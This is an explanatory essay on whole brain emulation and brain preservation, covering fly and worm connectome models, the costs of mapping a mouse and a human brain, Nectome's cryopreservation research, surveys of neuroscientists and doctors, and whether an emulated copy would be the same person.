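The thousand copies would achieve less than a thousand different designers would, because they would start with the same knowledge and habits and have many of the same ideas. The first emulation would be no more intelligent than the person whose brain it copied. Better computers would make emulations faster and more numerous, but someone would have to work out what to change to make them more intelligent. Experimenting on emulations would be easier than experimenting on living people, since a researcher could alter a copy and go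 back to a saved version if the change did harm.

Emulation offers a way round the complexity brake, Allen and Greaves's argument that the brain gets harder to understand the more closely scientists study it. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole system produces intelligence. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Those rules are hard to discover, however, and a brain scan reveals only some of them.

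### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation produces them by carrying out the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put this in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I the input from its senses. A rule f takes the brain to its next state, and a rule g turns its state into behaviour:

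x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), behaviour = g(x(t)).

A program can simulate a brain using a completely different rule, provided it gives nearly the same behaviour for the same input. It emulates the brain only if it follows the same rule as the brain, apart from how it labels the states. Even an emulation would not repeat the original's life exactly, because brains are noisy and small differences can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that its behaviour stay within the range the original might have shown under the same noise.

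Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

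A mere simulation of a scientist could still be useful, and AI models already do research without copying anyone's brain. But a simulation may fail in situations unlike those its makers fitted it to, and much of research consists of such situations.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. This criterion doesn't cover how accurately the model behaves, so a poor emulation could still meet it.

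### From a living brain to a running model

The work has four steps: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, fitting a model to both, and giving the model a body.

Researchers have to record brain activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from nearby neurons. In calcium imaging, a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active, so a microscope can follow large numbers of neurons at once. But it usually takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many neurons. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage, can follow single spikes, but so far only in short recordings.

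| Neurons recorded at once | Around 2008 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | a few hundred | several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | a few thousand | about 1 million, in mouse cortex |
| Voltage imaging | hundreds | tens of thousands |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, measured by both speed and the number of neurons recorded, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. No method has captured single spikes from 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. The closest approaches cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, but they are too slow to catch every spike. A million neurons is only about 1% of a mouse's brain, and physical limits may make it impossible to record a whole mammalian brain in this detail.

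Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and the synapses that join them. In 2025 dollars, the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent larval zebrafish connectomes cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years, a far slower improvement than the yearly doublings Kurzweil reported for brain scanning.

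The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain measures one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest such piece of a human brain is about the same size, but only around a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Electron microscopes also show very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires.

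Modellers must then turn the map into equations. They can treat each neuron as a switch that fires when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold, or divide it into compartments and track the ion channels in each. The detailed models need many values that nobody has measured. Fitting those values to recordings helps, but very different values can fit the same recording equally well. Experiments that use light to turn chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics) narrow the choice, because they show which neurons cause others to fire.

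Finally, the model needs a real or virtual body, so that its actions change what it senses next. Engineers must decide how strongly each sight or touch stimulates the sensory neurons, and how the output neurons move the muscles.

For mammals, scientists can expect complete brain maps but only partial recordings of neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to study small animals in which both can be complete, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and apply the result to larger brains. Nobody can yet make such predictions reliably, and without them even a perfect map of a human brain would not be enough to emulate it.

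### A fruit fly's brain in two equations

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much a map can reveal. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

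Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of this map. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations between spikes:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). The first equation pulls the voltage towards V + g over a time T of 20 milliseconds, and the second makes the input fade over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV. It then returns to rest and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches the neurons it connects to after 1.8 milliseconds and raises each one's g by 0.275 mV per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive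 through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The team tuned only the 0.275 mV value, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9. This motor neuron helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The other constants came from earlier experiments and models.

The team then tested the model against living flies. They stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, to see which would make MN9 fire, and used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted a response for 11 types, and 10 of these did make the proboscis extend. It predicted no response for the other 95, but 4 of them also made the proboscis extend. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, most types do not make the proboscis extend, so predicting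 no response every time would have been right for 87%.

Other predictions are more impressive because they were harder to guess. Scientists had thought one class of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding, and the experiments confirmed it. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, which was also correct.

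Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% if the one-by-one screen is excluded. Stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled at random. This is good evidence that the map contains much of the information needed to predict these reactions.

The model treats every neuron as identical apart from its connections and starts with all of them silent, although many real neurons fire continuously. Inhibitory neurons therefore have no effect in the model unless other neurons are active, and it missed one that triggers feeding, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals outside the synapses. The model contains no neuropeptides,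 hunger or learning. It predicts fixed reflexes remarkably well, but an emulated human researcher would also need to form memories.

### What the virtual fly's brain controls

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

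Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more cautious account. The team, which included Philip Shiu, connected his brain model to a published virtual fly body with 87 joints. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, the program stimulates the corresponding sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds before the cycle repeats.

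| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | measurement of a real fly's brain |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits others | software predictions from microscope images |
| Strength per synapse | one value for the whole brain, tuned on feeding |
| Which output neurons signal turning, walking or grooming | earlier experiments on flies |
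| How strongly those neurons steer the body | the engineers' choice, partly arbitrary |
| How the legs move | controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | a separate model, with little effect on behaviour |

The brain model thus selects an action, and the controllers carry it out. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

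*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a deliberately absurd animal, a worm's connectome attached to a fly's body. The researchers connected the fly's 148 body sensors at random to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The combined animal walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers think random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's.

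Lifelike movement is therefore almost no evidence that a brain model is accurate. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. The earlier tests of his brain model still hold, and the wiring clearly mattered in those. Eon could find out how much it matters in the virtual fly by shuffling the connections there too and checking whether the fly still feeds and grooms at the right moments.

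### Adding the nerve cord

Researchers have since mapped the nerve cord, which Eon left out. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, it showed that local circuits near the body parts involved often control behaviour, rather than a single command centre in the brain. If so, a model without the nerve cord lacks many of the circuits that control a fly's behaviour.

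In September, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger map, covering the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map has about 166,700 neurons, according to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and 12% of the neurons in the male's brain are wired differently from the female's. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date.

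Mineault considers the nerve cord a potential "game changer" for simulations, because modellers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles. Amateurs quickly used the male map to make virtual flies play video games. In most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the wiring contributed little to the flies' performance. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said the fly had overlearned one track and could not play others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome. Others changed the connection strengths until the fly performed the task, so the model no longer described a real fly's brain.

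Mineault also notes that even a complete connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or the neurons' electrical properties. Getting a full loop from sensation to movement to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* ought to be the easiest case. It is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, who is working towards emulating the worm at MIT, concludes that the failure to emulate it proves a wiring diagram alone is not enough.

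Zanichelli and colleagues' review supports this view. Most of the worm's neurons signal through smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so modellers need to know each cell's electrical properties, which researchers have measured directly in only a few types. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides. When one team activated neurons with light and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because chemicals carried them outside the synapses.

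The worm's wiring diagram is approximate, because it combines data from several animals and up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Recording neural activity in a living worm is also hard, because its soft body bends and its neurons shift as it crawls. One of the largest sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each.

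Existing models reproduce small parts of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the body sends nothing back to the nervous system. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, and its virtual worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. Its developers checked only five of the neurons against recordings of real cells and adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity looked right.

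Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predicted a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be only a simulation in the sense defined above, because the networks learn to continue a pattern of activity without reproducing what causes it.

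Lack of organised effort explains part of the failure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and no single laboratory has all the skills needed for the worm. In 2023 a group proposed measuring how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If somebody funded that project and it still didn't produce a working emulation, the case against emulating larger brains would be much stronger.

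The worm may also be unusually difficult for its size. Fly and mammal neurons rely more on spikes, which are easier to model, and that may be why a crude model of the fly predicts as much as it does. But the fly model succeeds on short reflexes and, like the worm models, fails where neuropeptides and ongoing activity matter.

### The cost of mapping a mouse and a person

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse's whole brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traced neurons by hand another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17.

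The essay now estimates $100 million and about five years. Nearly all of the saving has to come from the hand correction, which made up at least 96% of the Wellcome total. The essay credits three advances:

- In expansion microscopy, technicians soak tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as twenty times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then make out individual synapses, and chemical labels survive the process.
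- Protein barcodes, from the non-profit E11 Bio, give neurons different combinations of proteins, which show up as different colours. Software can then tell that two separated fragments belong to the same cell.
- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, traces and checks about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, about 170 copies running day and night could get through a mouse brain in five years.

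Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain. High-expansion imaging has worked on small samples of mouse cortex, while the systems that have imaged whole mouse brains quickly did so at lower resolution. The $100 million is therefore a forecast that still has to survive a first attempt. Dividing each estimate by the number of neurons puts it on the same scale as the costs that researchers have actually paid:

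| Basis | Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Human brain at the same cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm connectome | $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| Recent larval zebrafish | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Wellcome estimate | $103–304 | $7.2–21.3 billion | $9–26 trillion |
| Asimov Press estimate | $1.43 | $100 million | $123 billion |

Cost depends more on the volume of tissue than on the number of neurons, and a human brain is more than 2,000 times as large as a mouse's. Scaling the lowest estimate by volume gives $200–280 billion for a human brain, if every step works as hoped. The largest technology companies together spend more than that on equipment and buildings in a year.

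Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the images at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction would take about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes) for a human brain. The best AI compression shrinks such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total for a human brain to about 16–22 exabytes.

### Running a human brain

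The number of computers needed depends on how much detail the emulation needs, which nobody knows. If neurons are modeled simply, with one to five compartments each, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. On these assumptions, a single modern AI chip is fast enough to run a whole mouse brain but has only a fraction of the memory needed.

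If each human neuron needed no more computation and memory than a mouse neuron, emulating all 86 billion would take 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, a range that starts just above Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16. It would also take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, or 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Large AI companies already own more chips than that. Sending signals between the chips fast enough would be harder than obtaining them, and if an emulation had to include neuropeptides or the workings of individual proteins, the total requirements could be many times larger.

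In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a brain-sized network of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain has. The run showed that a computer can handle a network of this size, but it did not reproduce anybody's mind. An emulation meant to do research would also have to run much faster, because at this speed a month's thinking would take ten years.

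### When emulations might arrive

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. Eon could base the model on a complete mouse connectome only if somebody produced one much sooner than even the optimists expect. Asimov Press allows about five years for the map, and the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15. If Eon meets its deadline, its network will probably have the right number of neurons but largely guessed connections, like Fudan's.

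Forecasts for later steps differ much more. Asimov Press expects the first emulations of flies or larval fish within years, and thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades. Neuroscientists surveyed by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2024 generally expected it to take longer. Their median dates for a successful emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

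Most of those neuroscientists don't work on emulation and may have underestimated how quickly AI would reduce the cost of mapping. The people who do work on it have reasons to be hopeful, and Eon also needs to attract investors. But cheaper mapping helps with only one of the four steps. Preserving Hope predicts that uploading even a fly will take years of guiding glass electrodes into single cells, one cell type after another, to learn how each type responds to its inputs. There is also no agreed standard for when an emulation is good enough, so two laboratories could disagree about whether the same model had succeeded.

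AI could shorten all these timelines by designing experiments, running laboratory robots and fitting models. Emulation would then be a result of the AI feedback loop rather than a separate way to start an intelligence explosion. AI systems might already be designing chips before anyone could emulate a human chip designer.

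## Backing up a person's brain

A brain backup would be a stored record of one person's brain, detailed enough to restore that person later. This is a harder goal than emulation alone. A company that wanted a chip designer could accept an emulation with few childhood memories, but someone hoping to survive death probably could not.

Kurzweil compared people to computers without a backup, whose "mind file" disappears when the hardware fails. In his 2005 book, he called the end of the 2030s "a conservative projection" for uploading a brain to a computer. In the 2024 sequel, he expected nanobots to copy a living person's memories and personality by the early 2040s, and called the copy "You 2". The people now working on backups instead want to preserve the brain at death and leave the rest to later generations, which would take four steps:

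| Step | What it requires | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Keep the brain's fine structure intact for decades or longer | Good structure in samples from rabbits, rats and pigs; no whole human brain known to match them |
| Read | Map the structure, and perhaps the molecules, of the whole brain | Complete for a fruit fly; about a millionth of a human brain |
| Run | Turn the map into a working emulation | Not done for any animal |
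| Be the same person | Continue the original person's life, not just resemble them | No agreed test |

### Embalming before cooling

Cryonics, the practice of storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, dates from the 1960s. According to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*, technicians pump antifreeze through the blood vessels to keep ice crystals from crushing the cells, then cool the body until chemical reactions almost stop. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reports that Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, held more than 150 bodies and heads in liquid nitrogen by 2018.

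The antifreeze, or cryoprotectant, causes damage of its own. It draws water out of the brain, which shrinks until its connections are hard to make out. Aurelia Song, who later co-founded the company Nectome, developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy to avoid this. They published the method in 2015. It has four stages:

1. A pump flushes the blood out of the brain's vessels.
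2. The pump then circulates glutaraldehyde, an embalming chemical that links neighbouring proteins together and so holds the cells' structure in place.
3. Over several hours, the operators add cryoprotectant at a slowly rising concentration. The fixed tissue can wait, so there is no need to rush the antifreeze in and dry out the brain.
4. They cool the brain. In the original version it went to −135 °C, at which the fluid becomes a glass instead of forming ice.

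The hardest part was getting the cryoprotectant through the blood–brain barrier, the lining that stops many substances from passing from the blood into the brain. Pumping the cryoprotectant in slowly was not enough to keep the brain from shrinking.

A major drawback of the fixative is that the proteins it links no longer work, so warming alone could not revive the brain. Someone would have to scan it and build an emulation, or undo the chemistry molecule by molecule with tools that do not exist. Ordinary cryonics leaves open the possibility of restarting the tissue. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdas and colleagues, 2026) reported short-term recovery of the mouse hippocampus after cooling it to a glassy state, in slices and in the whole brain. This result is still far from reviving a mouse, and further from reviving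 a person.

Fahy has also re-examined how much damage ordinary cryonics does. His 2026 preprint includes samples from the brain of L. Stephen Coles, a gerontologist who died in 2014 and had arranged to be cryopreserved. According to the abstract reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, no ice formed in the human samples, and their cells and synapses were dehydrated but mostly intact. Diluting the cryoprotectant restored the normal shape of some neurons. These results are better for cryonics than many neuroscientists would have expected. But *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a sympathetic review of the preprint, points out that the team examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether anyone could trace the connections between neurons.

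### A prize for traceable brains

The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 because cryonics organisations had not published images good enough to settle that question. The foundation offered $100,000 for preserving a large mammal's brain so that its connectome stayed traceable and would very probably last at least a hundred years. Traceable means that an observer can follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

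Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* describes how Hayworth tested her entry. He spent three days watching her preserve, cool, rewarm and process a rabbit and a pig, and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then chose samples at random from different regions of the brain, and cut and imaged them himself. The images resolved details of 8 to 16 nanometres, while a synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who worked on the fly connectome, traced neurons through the images. They awarded Song's team the small-mammal prize in 2016 and the large-mammal prize in 2018.

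This was a careful test, and the foundation published all the images. Its main limitation for anyone planning a backup is that the animals were alive, under anaesthesia, when the fixative went in. Doing the same to a person would kill them. Nectome nevertheless proposed it for terminally ill customers in 2018, and its founders described the procedure as "100% fatal" (Fortune, 2018).

### Pigs preserved after death

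Nectome then spent years adapting the method so that it could begin after death. This was difficult because small blood vessels become blocked soon after the heart stops, and the fixative cannot reach the tissue they supply. Song at first hoped for a window of about two hours. She preserved the brain of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after his death from ALS, and considers it the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. But some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that even the better regions were not traceable.

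The company's preprint of March 2026 reported much better results in pigs. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) summarises the procedure, which began shortly after cardiac arrest and used the same sequence of flushing, fixing and adding cryoprotectant. Electron microscopes showed intact membranes and clear synapses in the well-preserved samples, and the researchers could trace the neurons' branches in three dimensions. Light microscopes showed whether the fixative had reached larger areas. In one pig, the team finished the surgery to connect the pump in four and a half minutes.

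The preprint put the limit for starting the pumping at about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest. When it began nearer 18 minutes, the cells had clearly broken down, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* that the limit rests on only one pig that the team preserved well, at 13.8 minutes, and two failures, at 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. The true limit for those pigs could lie anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, and it may vary considerably between animals.

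Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of brains that had lost all blood flow. Fluids reached less of the brain as the delay grew, but the studies did not agree on a sharp cut-off, and in some of them fluids still reached part of the brain after 30 or 60 minutes. Two of the review's four authors work at Nectome and, to their credit, describe the evidence for their company's limit plainly. Partial access is not enough for a backup, because whatever the unreached regions contained would be lost.

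Nectome uses a stricter limit of twelve minutes, based on experiments with rats. This rules out sudden deaths. It also rules out most slow natural deaths, because the brain often suffers damage before the heart stops. The company therefore plans to work only with terminally ill people who use Oregon's assisted-dying law. The patient would swallow the prescribed drugs, a doctor would confirm death, and the team would start at once. Hoodline reported in May 2026 that Nectome intended to invite volunteers within months and would require them to donate their bodies and brains for research.

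It is less certain how long a brain would last in storage than how it looks just after preservation. Nectome plans to keep bodies at about −32 °C, which is far cheaper than using liquid nitrogen. The preprint estimates that key molecules would degrade by only 0.1% in about 6,000 years at a similar temperature, but this is a calculation from chemistry. In a demonstration, Song kept half of a rat's brain at 60 °C for twelve hours, and it looked almost as good as the half she had kept cold. Song and Dever give a rule of thumb that reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling, so twelve hours at 60 °C would match about ten months at −32 °C. Reactions may slow more than that in cold, thick fluid, but the demonstration is still weak evidence that a brain would last for centuries.

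### The company's claims and its critics

Nectome sells preservations in advance, and a reader considering one gave the price as $100,000. In *Less Dead*, the post announcing the sales, the company says it has evidence that "we preserve all the information that would be needed for revival". The pig study supports a much weaker claim, that the wiring looks traceable in the places examined so far. Borys Wróbel of Nectome was more careful in the New Scientist report excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Major leap towards reanimation after death as mammal’s brain preserved*. He said the company offers to keep the body and brain "in the hope" that someone could one day reconstruct the person.

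The best outside check on the newer method came from Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. He then used a random number generator to choose slices from its brain and took them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley himself, so the company had little room to pick its best samples. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome, which the company received. However, his check covered only one rat, and no outside laboratory has yet repeated the pig result.

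Other scientists reject the whole project. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, called reanimation or simulation "an abjectly false hope" in a remark quoted by Fortune. The MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with Nectome after press coverage of how the company promoted its service (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). By then, twenty-five people had paid deposits, including Sam Altman, who told MIT Technology Review, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

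### What a still brain would have to contain

Fixation stops all electrical activity in the brain, and the voltage across neurons' membranes disappears, so anything stored only in ongoing activity is lost. This probably includes whatever the person was thinking about in the last few minutes, but there is good evidence that long-term memory does not depend on ongoing activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that these patients wake with their memories and personalities largely unchanged. Blocking protein production disrupts a memory while it is forming, but had no effect on recall when researchers did it six or more days later.

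Long-term memories must depend on something that lasts. The leading candidate is the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of each synapse. Others include chemical marks on a neuron's DNA, the insulation around its fibres, the mesh of molecules that surrounds some cells, and the number and type of ion channels, which affect how readily a neuron fires. Several of these may work together or duplicate one another. If connections and synapse sizes are enough, a good electron-microscope map might hold most of what a backup needs. The map would be missing something important if the exact mix of ion channels also matters, although the preserved tissue might still contain that information.

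When hippocampal neurons get cold, the small spines that carry many of their synapses disappear, then grow back in the same places when the neurons warm up. The neurons must therefore keep some record of where their spines belong. A preserved brain would need to contain either the spines or that record.

Worms offer a little direct evidence that memories can survive preservation. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that *C. elegans* worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers cryopreserved and revived them. Nobody has independently replicated this, and one of the paper's authors ran the original experiment. Because the worms were revived, the experiment also didn't test whether a memory can be read from a map of the brain.

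A fairer test of backups would be to train two groups of mice on different mazes, preserve their brains, and ask researchers who haven't been told which maze each mouse learned to identify it from the tissue alone. Success would show that researchers can recover at least one learned fact from a brain that will never function again. The test would cost far less than an emulation because it would require mapping only the relevant circuits.

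### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of memory. Thirty-three had published on the subject, and the other 279 had taken part in a conference on computational neuroscience. Of all 312, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength "rather than in molecular or subcellular details".

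The respondents disagreed about how finely somebody would have to examine a brain to read a memory. Most thought atomic detail unnecessary, but most also thought somebody would have to identify and locate at least some individual biomolecules. That seems to conflict with the 70.5%. Perhaps many respondents think a synapse holds its strength through molecules, so measuring the strength would mean measuring molecules.

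The survey also asked for probabilities, and told respondents to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would the brain retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories in theory? | 41% |
| Could it in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories, using recordings only from other animals of the species? | 40% |
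| The same, with recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% reflects a divided field more than a typical opinion. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, but there were too few specialists to rule out chance. The gap between the last two rows is bad news for people preserved today, because nobody can record most of the cells in a living human brain.

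Self-selection may have affected the result, since only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others who received the invitation responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have kept it from attracting a disproportionate number of brain preservation enthusiasts, and respondents received $20 or $75 regardless of their answers. The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in their preprint that they received a grant from CryoDAO, which funds cryopreservation research, that Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people, and that McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains.

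The same three researchers later surveyed 334 US doctors. The survey asked them to imagine a favorable case, in which a patient was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and scans and biopsies confirmed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston reports that the doctors' median estimate of the chance of eventual revival was 25%. Asked in words instead of numbers, 47% called revival implausible and 28% called it plausible. Zeleznikow-Johnston says he wants preservation to work and hoped for such results, and he has published the raw data.

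He points out that doctors routinely attempt treatments with a 25% chance of success or less. But the survival rate after resuscitation comes from counting patients, while nobody has ever revived a preserved person or other mammal. Doctors therefore get no feedback that would help them estimate the odds of revival, and they don't specialize in memory or emulation. Their answers are better evidence of what they would permit. About 71% would allow a dying patient to receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots and would help the fixative spread. And 44% thought it should be legal to begin preserving an unconscious assisted-dying patient before the heart stops, while 29% did not. Legalizing this could improve preservation more than years of laboratory work.

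Neither percentage is the chance that a particular customer will live again. Suppose an ideal preservation has a 40% chance of keeping the necessary information. Three more things must go right: the actual procedure must come close to the ideal, somebody must keep the body safe for perhaps a century, and people with the technology to revive it must choose to do so. If each of these had a 50% chance once the earlier conditions had been met, the overall chance would be 5%. The 50% figures are illustrative, but any estimate of a customer's chance has to include these steps.

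### Whether the copy would be the same person

Even a perfect emulation might not mean that the person who paid for it has survived. On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives if someone in the future has the right kind of connection to their memories, character and intentions. Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* presents a version in which the self is a pattern of information, and quotes Hayworth's hope that preservation would let people "hit pause" for a few centuries. On this view, even a pause that long is no different from sleep or an operation that stops brain activity, which interrupt consciousness without ending a life.

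Copying is a problem for this view. If a company ran two emulations of the same brain, both would remember the same childhood, but they would be two people, so they could not both be identical to the one who died. Kurzweil raised a similar problem in 2005, saying he would object if someone scanned him in his sleep and announced in the morning that his old brain was no longer needed. He thought gradually replacing the brain's parts would avoid the problem, but that solution is not available for a preserved brain.

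Philosophers who hold a bodily view, such as Eric Olson, say that a person is a living human organism. When the organism dies, so does the person, and the emulation is somebody new who wrongly remembers having lived before. Duplicates are easy for this view to handle, since no emulation is the original person. Its least attractive consequence is that if surgeons moved someone's working cerebrum into another body, the person might stay behind with the rest of the old body.

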